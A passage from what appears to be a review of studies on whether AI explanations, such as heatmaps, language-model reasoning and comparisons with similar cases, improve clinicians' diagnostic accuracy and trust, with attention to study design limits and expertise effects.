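The AI was right about eight of the ten cases, so a clinician who always copied it could have expected to score about 80 per cent. The comparison also has no condition with the AI's prediction alone, so any benefit could have come from the risk score, the charts, the attention-based importance scores or the written summary.

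Screen recordings of 12 participants showed that senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts used the software to challenge the AI, while juniors used it to structure their own analysis. But the juniors may have checked the AI's output less and accepted it more, which would fit their lower accuracy. Only three participants were juniors, too few to tell which interpretation is right. Participants had mixed opinions of the language model's summary, and one chief physician dismissed its suggestions as "boilerplate".

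Trials that give doctors a language model have the same problem on a larger scale. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a randomised trial from late 2023 in which physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Both groups could use the usual resources, and one could also use a language model. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

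The trial measures the value of access to a language model. Physicians with access receive the model's answers and reasoning together and can ask further questions, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the reasoning. A trial that could would need to show some physicians only the model's answer and others the same answer with its reasoning, and include wrong answers.

The text in the study by Kayser and colleagues came from a much smaller model and was usually a sentence long, so their results may not apply to a chain of thought. Longer reasoning gives a doctor more statements to check against the patient, but it takes longer to read and can make a wrong answer sound better supported.

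### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because the AI's error rate differs between them. When the AI is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades doctors to agree with it looks useful. The type of error also matters, because occasional mistakes may come with odd-looking heatmaps that make a doctor suspicious, while a systematically biased model can repeatedly produce the same reasonable-looking map.

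Expertise also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations helped physicians who don't specialize in reading X-rays. But in the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with little experience of the magnifying technique lost the most accuracy when shown explanations. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between radiography students and qualified radiographers, but it grouped the radiographers together regardless of experience.

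These results are easier to reconcile if an explanation helps only when the reader can check it and has not already noticed what it shows. A specialist may have seen the pale patch before the heatmap appears. A beginner may not be able to tell whether the highlighted area is abnormal, and so has little choice but to believe the AI. Doctors between these extremes might benefit most, but researchers would need to test doctors with several levels of expertise on the same cases to find out.

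How easily a doctor can check an explanation depends on the task. A radiologist can look at a highlighted area and see whether it contains a fracture. The physicians in the sepsis simulation had nothing in the room to confirm that a dose was right, so they could verify little in the explanations.

The format of an explanation can change its effect even within one task. Famiglini and colleagues (2024) found that 16 clinicians diagnosed more accurately with heatmaps drawn from the network's earlier layers in traditional colours than with heatmaps from later layers. In the breast-imaging study, more detail lowered accuracy. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, adding a heatmap to a text explanation reduced over-reliance.

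The only two studies in the review with positive safety results changed the format more radically, by asking clinicians to compare evidence. In one, Cabitza and colleagues (2024) gave 16 clinicians similar earlier cases instead of a heatmap over the AI's answer, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In the other, Cabitza and colleagues (2025) gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. They diagnosed more accurately than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability.

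Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these formats work because they make clinicians weigh alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted region. This is plausible, but the two studies came from the same research group and had only 26 participants in total, and the gain in the first study was small, at 2.1 points.
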